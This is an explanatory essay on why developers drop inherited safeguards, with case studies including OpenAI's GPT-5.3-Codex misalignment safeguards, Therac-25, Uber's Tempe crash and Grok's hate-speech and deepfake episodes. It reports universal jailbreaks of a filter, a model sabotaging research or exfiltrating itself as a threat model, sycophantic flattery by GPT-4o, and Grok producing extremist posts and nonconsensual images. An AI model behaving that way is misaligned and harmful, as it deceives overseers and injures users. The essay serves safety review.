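# When AI Developers Drop Inherited Safeguards Because Their System Is Different

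## What counts as dropping an inherited safeguard

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) seldom design the safety measures for a new model from scratch. Most measures come from the developer's earlier systems, from common practice in the AI industry, or from an older field of engineering such as computer security. An inherited safeguard is a safety practice that comes from one of these sources. Developers sometimes remove one, or fail to carry it over, because they judge that a new system or its intended use differs from what came before. An exemption claim is the argument that this difference justifies dropping the safeguard.

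Many claims that a system does not need an inherited safeguard are sound. For example, a model that only writes text for a person to read does not need the isolation that engineers build around a program that runs commands. But a mistaken claim can look just as reasonable when a developer makes it, and the missing safeguard may not matter until the system is attacked, given an unusual task or used by a few million people.

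### Four kinds of safeguard

A content filter blocks certain requests or outputs. It can be a rule, a refusal trained into the model, or a classifier (a separate program that sorts text into categories). It is meant to stop users from getting dangerous help, such as working attack code, from a model able to supply it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a programming model, describes a two-stage filter. A fast classifier picks out anything about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model determines whether the user may see it. On deliberately hard examples, the slower model flagged 77.8% of the prompts it should have, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were flagged correctly. False alarms interfere with legitimate work, which gives developers a continuing reason to want a filter removed.

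Red-teaming is an attempt, before or after release, to make a system fail or cause harm, so that the developer finds weaknesses before attackers do. Red-teamers spent 3,526 hours on the reasoning stage of that filter. They found six complete universal jailbreaks, which are tactics that each drew forbidden output on all six sample requests. They also found 132 other items that the filter should have blocked but let through. Developers usually publish such results in a system card, also called a model card, which describes a model's safety tests and limits.

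Staged release gives people access in steps, with a check between steps. Some faults show up only in real use, and a small first step keeps them from reaching everyone at once. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests candidate updates to ChatGPT on a small number of users before the full launch.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach. It matters most for AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or browsing. The sandbox limits the damage if an agent makes a mistake or follows hostile instructions hidden in a web page (a prompt injection). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has no network access by default and can edit files only in the user's current project.

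Developers surround the models their customers use with production safeguards, which are filters, standing instructions, reviews and monitors. The same model may run inside the company without these safeguards.

### The exemption claim, step by step

Written out, the claim has this form:

1. The safeguard controls hazard H.
2. H arises from feature F.
3. The new system lacks F, or controls H another way.
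4. So the safeguard can go.

The GPT-5.3-Codex card contains an unusually clear example. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks, includes safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their research. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability, and the framework's wording could suggest that this alone triggered the safeguards for use inside the company. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had meant to require them only when such capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had no evidence that this model had that autonomy. Here H is a model that sabotages research or smuggles itself out, and F is hacking skill combined with autonomy. By OpenAI's account, the model had only the hacking skill.

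Step 1 can be too narrow. OpenAI says that blocking an agent's network access helps prevent prompt injection, data theft, and accidental connections to malicious sites. A developer who reasons that an agent needs no block because it handles no confidential data has addressed only data theft. This problem is worse for red-teaming, because part of its purpose is to uncover risks that nobody has listed. A with-and-without comparison, which runs the same tasks with the safeguard on and off, can measure what the safeguard prevents, but only on the tasks that someone thought to include.

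Step 2 is a causal theory that sabotage requires one model that can work alone for a long time, and it may be wrong. Many short runs, with notes left from one to another, might be enough, and agents at OpenAI passed work along in roughly that way in July 2026.

Step 3 usually carries most of the weight. Its first half, that the system lacks F, is close to what writers on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use) call an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what such an argument must establish:

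- A red team has identified how the system could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restrained it.
- The team has designed proxy tasks, such that a system unable to do them could not carry out those strategies.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after training aimed at them.
- That training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
- The system will go on failing as it learns or as people modify it.
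- The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the system are.

OpenAI's claim was weakest where it relied on proxies. The company said in the card that it had no robust evaluation for long-range autonomy and used substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that capability out, yet it treated autonomy as absent when it could not measure that well either. OpenAI also reports in the card that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. Government experts were running the work, so this does not prove autonomy, but a reviewer would want to know how OpenAI weighed it.

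A true claim of this kind can also stop being true. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that by July 2026 critics were pointing to newer OpenAI models that had reportedly operated independently for days, and asking where the safeguards were. Claims based on what a system can access, rather than what it can do, may become false soonest. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that a highly autonomous system could gain the missing access itself, without its deployer intending it.

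The second half of step 3, that something else controls H, corresponds to a control argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will have to move from inability arguments to control arguments as models cross dangerous thresholds. The two are easy to confuse. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups a model that is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used" with a model trained to refuse harmful requests. The difference is important for an exemption claim because someone may train the refusal away or talk the model out of it. A trained refusal is therefore a control and needs testing like any other.

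Substitute controls also have to work when the first control has failed. OpenAI judged that the six universal jailbreaks should not block the release, partly because of the depth of its other safeguards, including action against abusive accounts. But one trigger for reviewing an account is a flag from the filter that the jailbreaks evade. OpenAI says it also uses other signals, which may be enough, but the claim needs evidence that they are.

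Even if the first three steps hold, step 4 does not quite follow, because some safeguards also produce information. A developer that drops a monitor or a round of red-teaming loses one way to notice that step 3 is no longer true. Reinstatement, which means restoring a dropped safeguard or an equivalent after a failure, then cannot happen until someone notices the failure some other way.

### The grounds developers give

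Developers fill in step 3 with a fairly short list of differences:

- New design: the system has a different build or purpose, so the old safeguard has little bearing on it. OpenAI said this of conversational safety tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, though it ran them anyway.
- Below the frontier: the model is not among the most capable, so it adds little danger. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch, in a story excerpted by AllSides (2025), that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model".
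- Experimental version: the full procedure starts at full release. Google publishes technical reports only for models past the experimental stage, according to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*.
- Internal use only: customers will never touch the model, so production safeguards need not apply. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not extended them to all internal evaluations.
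- Isolated test: the walls around the test stand in for other protections.
- Another layer does the job: a different safeguard already covers the hazard, as OpenAI argued about the jailbreaks.

A developer can also drop a safeguard by arguing the reverse, that an update is too similar to the last version to need fresh testing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that it expected to be "fairly subtle". The company tested it, and most results looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and it normally reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products. The updated model flattered people, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days and later concluded that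 there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Several changes that had each looked beneficial seem to have caused the harm in combination, and judging the size of each change separately will miss such an effect.

### Which cases count

A case counts as dropping an inherited safeguard if the safeguard already existed, the developer removed it or did not carry it over, and the reason the developer gave at the time was that the system or its use was different.

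Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the first two conditions. Fortune (2025) recounted that Google had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. As of 9 April 2025, Google had released the new model without its model card. It said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". As far as outsiders could tell, the lapse was in publishing, not testing. Codex's network block fails the third condition because, although OpenAI relaxed the safeguard, nobody claimed that the agent had become different. OpenAI first launched the cloud version with no network access, then let users turn it on because they had asked for the choice.

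GPT-5.3-Codex is a borderline case. OpenAI had committed in writing to the misalignment safeguards, but the question of applying them on cybersecurity grounds first arose with this model, and OpenAI denies that the commitment covered it.

Developers do not always put their reasons on record before something goes wrong. Insisting on the third condition to the letter would therefore exclude some of the most instructive failures, and it is better to admit them with a label that shows how good the evidence for the reason is:

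| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated at the time | The developer gave the reason when it made or announced the decision | The autonomy argument in the GPT-5.3-Codex card |
| Given afterwards | The developer gave the reason once the outcome was known | OpenAI's account of its July 2026 test conditions |
| Inferred by others | Critics, reporters or researchers supplied the reason | A critic's view that OpenAI called its rule ambiguous to avoid admitting a breach |

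*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the critic in the last row, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. One decision can thus have a separate label for each reason offered. The labels are based on how a reason is documented, not whether it is true, since a reason stated at the time can be a pretext and an outsider's inference can be correct. Reasons stated at the time have the advantage of not being shaped by hindsight, so a reviewer can compare them with what the developer knew then.

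Some developers drop a safeguard openly because it costs too much, slows a launch or conflicts with their views about what an AI should be free to say. Those decisions may be better or worse than exemption claims, but they need a different kind of review because the developer has asserted no difference to check. In practice, motives are mixed. A developer that finds its model is below the frontier also avoids the work of writing a system card. OpenAI (2026) explained that it ran its July evaluation without production classifiers because it wanted to see the models' maximum ability, and in the next sentence described the environment as "highly isolated". A reviewer rarely has to settle which motive was the real one, because any difference the developer asserted can be checked regardless of its other motives.

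### Why the known cases are mostly failures

When a developer drops a safeguard and no harm follows, the developer and reporters have little reason to publicize it. The public record therefore heavily overrepresents removals that went wrong.

It is also a poor record of those. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a funnel that an incident must pass through to enter a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, record it and report it; the database must then pick up the report and find that it fits its definitions. The biases at these steps multiply. If each of the six steps let through half the incidents that reached it (an invented figure), fewer than 2% would enter the database. A harmless removal can't pass the first step, because there is no harm to detect.

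The incidents that get recorded depend on who reports them. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that the AI Incident Database, a large public collection, draws almost exclusively on English-language media, and that a single prolific contributor often supplies many of the reports on one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. The entries also usually don't show why a safeguard was missing. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that these databases depend on public or voluntary information and so tend to leave out sensitive internal material, which is where a developer's reasoning would be.

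Exemption claims look more dangerous than they are when successful removals go unreported, and safer when harms do. The failure rate of these claims is the number of harmful removals divided by the number of all removals, and nobody outside the companies knows either figure. The known cases can still show how a claim goes wrong and which check would have caught it.

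## Finding out what the old safeguard prevented

An exemption claim starts by naming the hazard the safeguard controls, and a reviewer has to establish that this is the right hazard before asking whether it is gone. This can be hard because the people who built the safeguard may have left without writing down their reasons, and a safeguard that works prevents the accidents that would show what it is for.

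### Chesterton's fence

The rule of finding out first is known as Chesterton's fence, after a passage in *The Thing* (1929) by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. A reformer sees no use for a fence built across a road and proposes to remove it. A wiser reformer answers that not seeing its use is a reason to leave it standing, and that the first may ask to remove it only after finding out what it was for. People seldom build a fence for nothing, so if its purpose is a mystery, the reformer has most likely missed something.

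The rule allows developers to remove a safeguard once they know why it was added. Some safeguards have outlived their reason, and keeping them costs money, takes time and causes false alarms. Companies testing self-driving cars began with people at the wheel, and Waymo has since removed the driver from many of its cars, a decision evaluated in a later section. Sometimes nobody can find out why a safeguard was added, and the rule, read literally, would then keep it in place forever. In that case, the developer has to learn what the safeguard does by comparing results with and without it.

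The rule also has a gap, because it directs attention to why someone built the fence, and the fence may since have gained functions its builder never had in mind. Two accidents from older fields of engineering show how much can depend on those functions.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian government-owned company. It treated shallow tumors with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays made by converting that beam. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. Leveson and Turner pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and government files. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL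 developed and managed the software is incomplete.

Before the Therac-25, AECL built two machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with a French company, CGR. Both were older CGR designs with a minicomputer added for convenience. The hardware could run without the computer, and it kept the industry's standard interlocks, devices that physically stop a machine from operating in an unsafe state. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to monitor the scanning that spreads the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the outset. It chose not to duplicate all of the hardware protection and relied on software for much of what the interlocks had done.

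Others have inferred AECL's reason for that choice. Leveson and Turner suggest that companies in this position either find hardware backups too expensive or trust software more than hardware. But AECL did document one relevant assumption at the time. In a March 1983 safety analysis, it wrote that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the calculation. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong type of beam at four in a billion and gave no justification. The analysis that was supposed to show the machine was safe therefore excluded errors in the software AECL relied on to control the hazard.

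The best-understood overdoses happened at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, moved the cursor back up, corrected the letter and carried on. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, but because of a flaw in the program, it checked for edits only during the first part of that time. If the operator finished a correction within the eight seconds, one part of the program missed it and kept the old settings, while another part used it to position the turntable, which held the equipment for each type of beam. The machine could then fire with settings that didn't match the turntable's position, and the software apparently had no check for that.

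The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated an underdose and a low-priority pause. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads on a spot about a centimeter square. He died five months later. Another patient at the center died after the same thing happened in April. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, which took practice because it appeared only when the typist was fast.

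The Therac-20 had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on the Therac-20 whenever a new class of students began using it. This had gone on since the machine arrived, sometimes three times a week and then not for months. After hearing about Tyler, Borger experimented and found that certain odd editing sequences blew the fuses. Leveson and Turner explain that AECL's engineers had reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25. On the Therac-20, the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance.

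The interlocks came from designs that predated computer control, so their designers almost certainly did not intend them to catch programming errors. In Chicago, however, they were catching such errors. If someone at AECL had asked why the interlocks were there, the answer would probably have been about hardware faults, and an engineer could have replied in good faith that software now checked for those. The answer to Chesterton's question would have been true, but it would have omitted the interlocks' most important function, which was catching programming errors.

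There had been evidence of the missing function, however. Each time a fuse blew, the safeguard was working, though it looked as if the machine was unreliable. Before dropping a safeguard, a developer should therefore review the times it was triggered, especially those that staff dismissed as a nuisance. For a content filter, this means reviewing blocked requests, and for a sandbox, refused connections.

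The interlocks also made the software's record look better than it was, because the shared routines had built up any good record on the Therac-20 with interlocks in place. Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that software is safe in a new system because it was used extensively in an old one. The same caution applies to an AI model that has caused no trouble behind a filter, since that record is evidence about the model and the filter together.

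The missing interlocks do not explain every detail of the six accidents. The last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, came from a different bug. The program skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever a counter was at zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press a button on one of those passes, and a patient due to receive 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. Leveson and Turner do not report this bug in the Therac-20, and they could not establish which errors caused the first three overdoses. But a device that checked the turntable independently of the computer could have detected a wrong position whichever bug caused it.

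After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the Canadian radiation regulator and a consultant hired by the clinic each recommended an independent check on the turntable. AECL instead modified a switch it suspected, although it could not reproduce the failure, and claimed that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient at Yakima developed strange burns that December, the hospital's staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that figure.

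Hardware protection came back only after the sixth overdose. In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine use of the machine until it had a fuller set of corrections, including a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL's final plan, issued that July, contained these protections among others:

- a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse
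- a sensor that showed operators the turntable's exact position
- a block on the beam whenever the turntable was between positions or set for aligning the patient

A later safety analysis added interlocks to back up the software that controlled beam scanning and energy. A consultant had inspected that code and found no faulty path through it, but the code was too complex for the inspection to give much confidence. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the added hardware and software features would prevent catastrophe. The old interlocks had provided the same kind of protection by limiting the harm from faults that nobody had found yet.

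Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that later engineers do not accidentally undo those decisions. This would help any developer that inherits a safeguard. But for the Therac interlocks, someone would have had to add to the original design note years later, when the fuses started to blow.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The employee behind the wheel, who was there to take over if necessary, was streaming a television show on her phone.

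The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes, and criticizes the removal of two safeguards.

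One was the collision protection Volvo built into the XC90, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake automatically. It worked when a person drove the car and switched off whenever Uber's computer took control. Volvo and Uber gave investigators two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Uber officials also said, according to Streetsblog, that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver. All of these reasons were given afterwards.

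They explain why the two systems were hard to run together, but not whether the car still needed the protection. People would still step into the road, whoever was driving. Removing the protection was safe only if something else would brake for them, and Uber was relying on its own software and the operator to do that.

Uber's software braked less readily than Volvo's. When it detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking while it checked that the danger was real or the operator took over. Uber said it added this delay because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary maneuvers. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked with up to about three quarters of the force the car could manage on that road, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, even if braking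 hard would have made the impact less severe.

That left the operator, and in September and October 2017 Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Previously, one had watched the road from the driver's seat while the other sat alongside with a laptop, monitoring the car's path and noting unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler. The company told the NTSB that one person could now do both jobs and that using one operator per car allowed it to put more test cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators.

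The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | about 45 | The classification switched between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, and the software predicted no collision |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software registered an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
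| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software registered a bicycle fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer around it, and the one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ended, the alert sounded and the software started a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the wheel |

The car slowed somewhat before the alert only because it was approaching a planned right turn. The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

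The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and each time it changed its classification it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out where she was heading. Yet Uber knew that people cross roads this way. Its training course used motorized dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Anyone trying to find out what hazard Volvo's braking system guarded against could have learned a lot from Uber's driving instructors.

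Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 runs, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

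Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was traveling at about 43 or 44 mph, at the upper limit of the system's stated range for pedestrians. But a physical test supports the simulation. Thatcham Research, a British organization, drove the same model of car at the same speed toward a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed a great deal. The NTSB concluded more cautiously that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

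The timings also suggest that Uber's system lost more braking time by waiting than by recognizing the emergency late. It recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds after Volvo's system would have begun to brake in the simulation, but then delayed braking for nearly all of the remaining time. Uber had a substitute for the safeguard it had switched off, and both could in principle brake for a pedestrian, but the NTSB found that the substitute performed worse in some respects.

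### What Uber restored

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, with both safeguards back in place. Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on while Uber's computer was driving. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system should take priority when both tried to brake. The incompatibility had been real, but the companies resolved it in nine months once they had a strong enough reason. A reviewer who is told that a safeguard is incompatible with a new system should ask how much work it would take to make them compatible, and compare that with the harm the hazard could cause.

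Uber also returned to two operators per car. The one in the passenger seat handled the tablet and also kept watch. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber also changed its driving software. It removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to soften a crash it could not avoid, and made the software account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so its result is weak evidence of how the change would have worked at 45 mph in Tempe.

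In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber still kept Volvo's system as a backup to the improved software. The simulation was weak evidence that the backup was unnecessary, because it covered a crash that Uber's engineers had already studied in detail, and a backup is most useful in crashes that engineers have not anticipated.

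### Listing what each safeguard did

Both companies could name a substitute for the old safeguard, but neither substitute did everything the safeguard had done. A short written exercise can expose such gaps before a company removes a safeguard. Engineers also have more formal methods, called hazard analysis, which a later section covers, but this exercise needs only the people who know the system and perhaps an afternoon.

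1. **Name the hazard.** Describe it as harm to someone, rather than as a failing of the part that the new system replaces. If Uber had defined the hazard as "a human driver fails to brake", a car that drove itself would have seemed to remove it. "The car hits someone because whatever is driving it fails to brake" applies to both kinds of car.
2. **List every function the safeguard served, including unintended ones.** Design records give the intended functions. The others are more likely to turn up in records of when the safeguard was triggered, in reports of near misses, and in conversations with the people who work beside it.
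3. **Name what now serves each function.** Say how well it does so and what it depends on. If a function is no longer needed, write down why. If nothing serves it, leave the entry blank, so that whoever approves the removal knows which risk they are accepting.

A separate device considered in the third step may not be independent of the main system. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

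For the Uber car as it was in March 2018, the list might look like this:

| Safeguard removed | Function | What served it instead | How well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's braking | Brake for a person in the road | Uber's software, then the operator | The software waited a second, and braked hard only if that would prevent the crash |
| Volvo's braking | Soften a crash that is unavoidable | The operator | The software offered only a gradual slowdown |
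| Volvo's warning | Alert the driver to a collision ahead | Uber's audible alert | It came 0.2 seconds before impact, against 2.5 in Volvo's simulation |
| Volvo's system as a whole | Catch errors by the driving software (unintended) | The operator | No automatic check remained |
| Second operator | Record unusual events | The tablet, which the remaining operator used | Well enough, though she sometimes had to look away from the road |
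| Second operator | Watch for hazards | The remaining operator | Nobody covered her lapses |
| Second operator | Keep the driver attentive by being there (unintended) | A camera facing the operator | Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings |

The fifth row shows what a sound exemption claim looks like. The tablet had made a second note-taker unnecessary, and if the second operator had only taken notes, Uber could have removed the position at little risk.

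The operator appears in five of the seven rows, and the other two concern ways of alerting or supervising her. Someone who reviewed the two removals separately could have approved each because she was there to make up for what was removed. She was also a weaker substitute than she seemed, because people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures and get worse as failures become rarer, according to research the NTSB cites. As Uber's software improved, its operators would have become less likely to catch the remaining mistakes.

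## Checking the claim that a content filter is not needed

A content filter is usually several safeguards working together, so listing its functions takes more care than listing those of a single interlock or a second driver. A developer who proposes to drop "the filter" often means only one part of it, and perhaps nobody knows how well the other parts work without that one.

### How the layers depend on each other

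Developers can block harmful output at five points:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer removes harmful material before the model learns from it | It takes out harmless material too, and changing it means retraining |
| Trained refusals | Further training makes the model turn down certain requests | Users can talk the model out of them |
| System instructions | The model receives standing text, the system prompt, with every request | One changed sentence can alter every reply |
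| Separate classifiers | Another program checks the request, the output or both | They miss what their designers did not foresee, and raise false alarms |
| Limits on accounts | The company checks ages, restricts features or suspends offenders | Suspension comes only after the harm |

Suppose that three layers each miss one harmful request in ten. If they fail independently, one request in 1,000 gets past all three, and removing any layer raises that to one in 100. But two layers may miss the same requests. For example, a request phrased as fiction might get past both a trained refusal and a classifier. If those two always fail together, they amount to a single layer, so removing one of them changes nothing, while removing the third raises the failure rate from one in 100 to one in ten. A reviewer therefore needs to know which requests each layer misses, as well as how many.

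An outer layer can hide the weakness of an inner one, as the Therac-20's interlocks hid its software bug. One layer can also weaken another. For example, a system instruction can weaken a trained refusal that would otherwise have held. Instructions are the easiest layer to edit. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune that changing them can alter a model's behavior quickly, without a full update. That speed is useful in an emergency, but it also makes it easy to skip the testing a new model would get.

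### Stable Diffusion's optional filter

An early dispute about where to put the filter concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the British company Stability AI released in August 2022. Anyone could download the model and run it at home. It came with a safety checker, a classifier that compared each finished picture with a list of sexual concepts and blacked out the matches. Users could turn the checker off by editing a line or two of code. Later that year, the computer scientist Javier Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered the checker and found that it did not check for violence or gore.

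Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, said at the time that people were responsible for using the technology ethically and legally. He was saying who should answer for harm, without claiming that the system was less dangerous than others. OpenAI ran its rival generator, DALL-E 2, on its own servers, where it could enforce filters and close accounts. Stability AI could do neither once someone had downloaded its model, so it had more reason than OpenAI to build protection into the model itself.

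It did so in version 2.0 that November, by removing pictures from the training data that an automated classifier rated as likely to be adult. Mostaque argued that an open model could not safely include both children and sexual content, because users could combine them. Many users objected to what they saw as censorship, and some complained that the model now drew human bodies badly. The second complaint was factual, and Stability AI conceded it. The filter had thrown out many harmless pictures of people, so in December the company released version 2.1 with a less aggressive filter that still excluded adult material.

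### Grok's extremist posts in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. A user who tags Grok in a post on X gets a public reply. Musk promotes it as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Grok had fewer guardrails than some competitors, which Musk said made it "maximally truth-seeking".

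That article appeared in February 2025, after an xAI employee had changed Grok's system instructions without asking anyone. Users discovered that the new instructions told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorized modification and promised that employees would no longer be able to change the instructions without review. xAI also began publishing the instructions. By summer, it had twice seen how much damage an unreviewed edit to them could do.

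On Sunday 6 July, xAI published new instructions telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. On Tuesday, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and treated a Jewish surname as a sign of extremism. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day.

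The company blamed something else. In xAI's *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025), it explained that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added a set of outdated instructions to the ones Grok was already using. They remained active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 p.m. the next day. To find the cause, engineers removed instructions and watched how the behavior changed, a with-and-without comparison done after the harm. They blamed three lines:

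- one saying that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct
- one telling it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post
- one telling it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging

xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" and to repeat any hate speech already in the thread. The underlying model had not changed. If this account is right, a few sentences in one layer of the system were enough to override the refusals in another.

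The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't cover everything. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025) describes Grok repeating stereotypes about Jewish executives in Hollywood before xAI published the new instructions, and so before the faulty code went live. In May, Grok had also questioned how many Jews the Nazis murdered, which xAI attributed to that month's unauthorized change. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published instructions. The line may have been written before xAI began publishing them. Even so, outsiders could not confirm xAI's account from the public record, and xAI did not publish everything Grok received.

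xAI wrote that it normally evaluates and red-teams Grok, including its instructions, before releasing changes. It did not say whether the faulty code update had gone through those tests, though it added further pre-release checks afterwards. On the evening of 8 July, Grok's official account also announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This suggests that until then Grok had no effective check on its finished replies. A classifier at that point could have stopped many of the posts whichever instruction was to blame.

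The hazard was also already known. In 2016, users of the same social network, then called Twitter, got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to praise Hitler less than 24 hours after its release. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the language models behind chatbots are initially trained on unfiltered online data. Anyone loosening Grok's instructions should have expected that it could write such posts.

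### Grok's edited photographs

The second failure began with a limit that xAI had at first kept. In August 2025 it released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator whose "Spicy" setting could produce nudity. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), a coalition of 15 groups asked US authorities to investigate. The coalition noted that in tests on 11 August the setting was not available for real photos that users uploaded. It warned that removing this limit was "a small moderation choice" that xAI could make at any moment, and that doing so would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

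In December, xAI built its editing tools into X, where anyone could tag Grok under another person's photo and ask it to edit the picture. The Consumer Federation of America pointed out in January that the earlier app had made it somewhat harder to use real photos. Users asked Grok to put women and children in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

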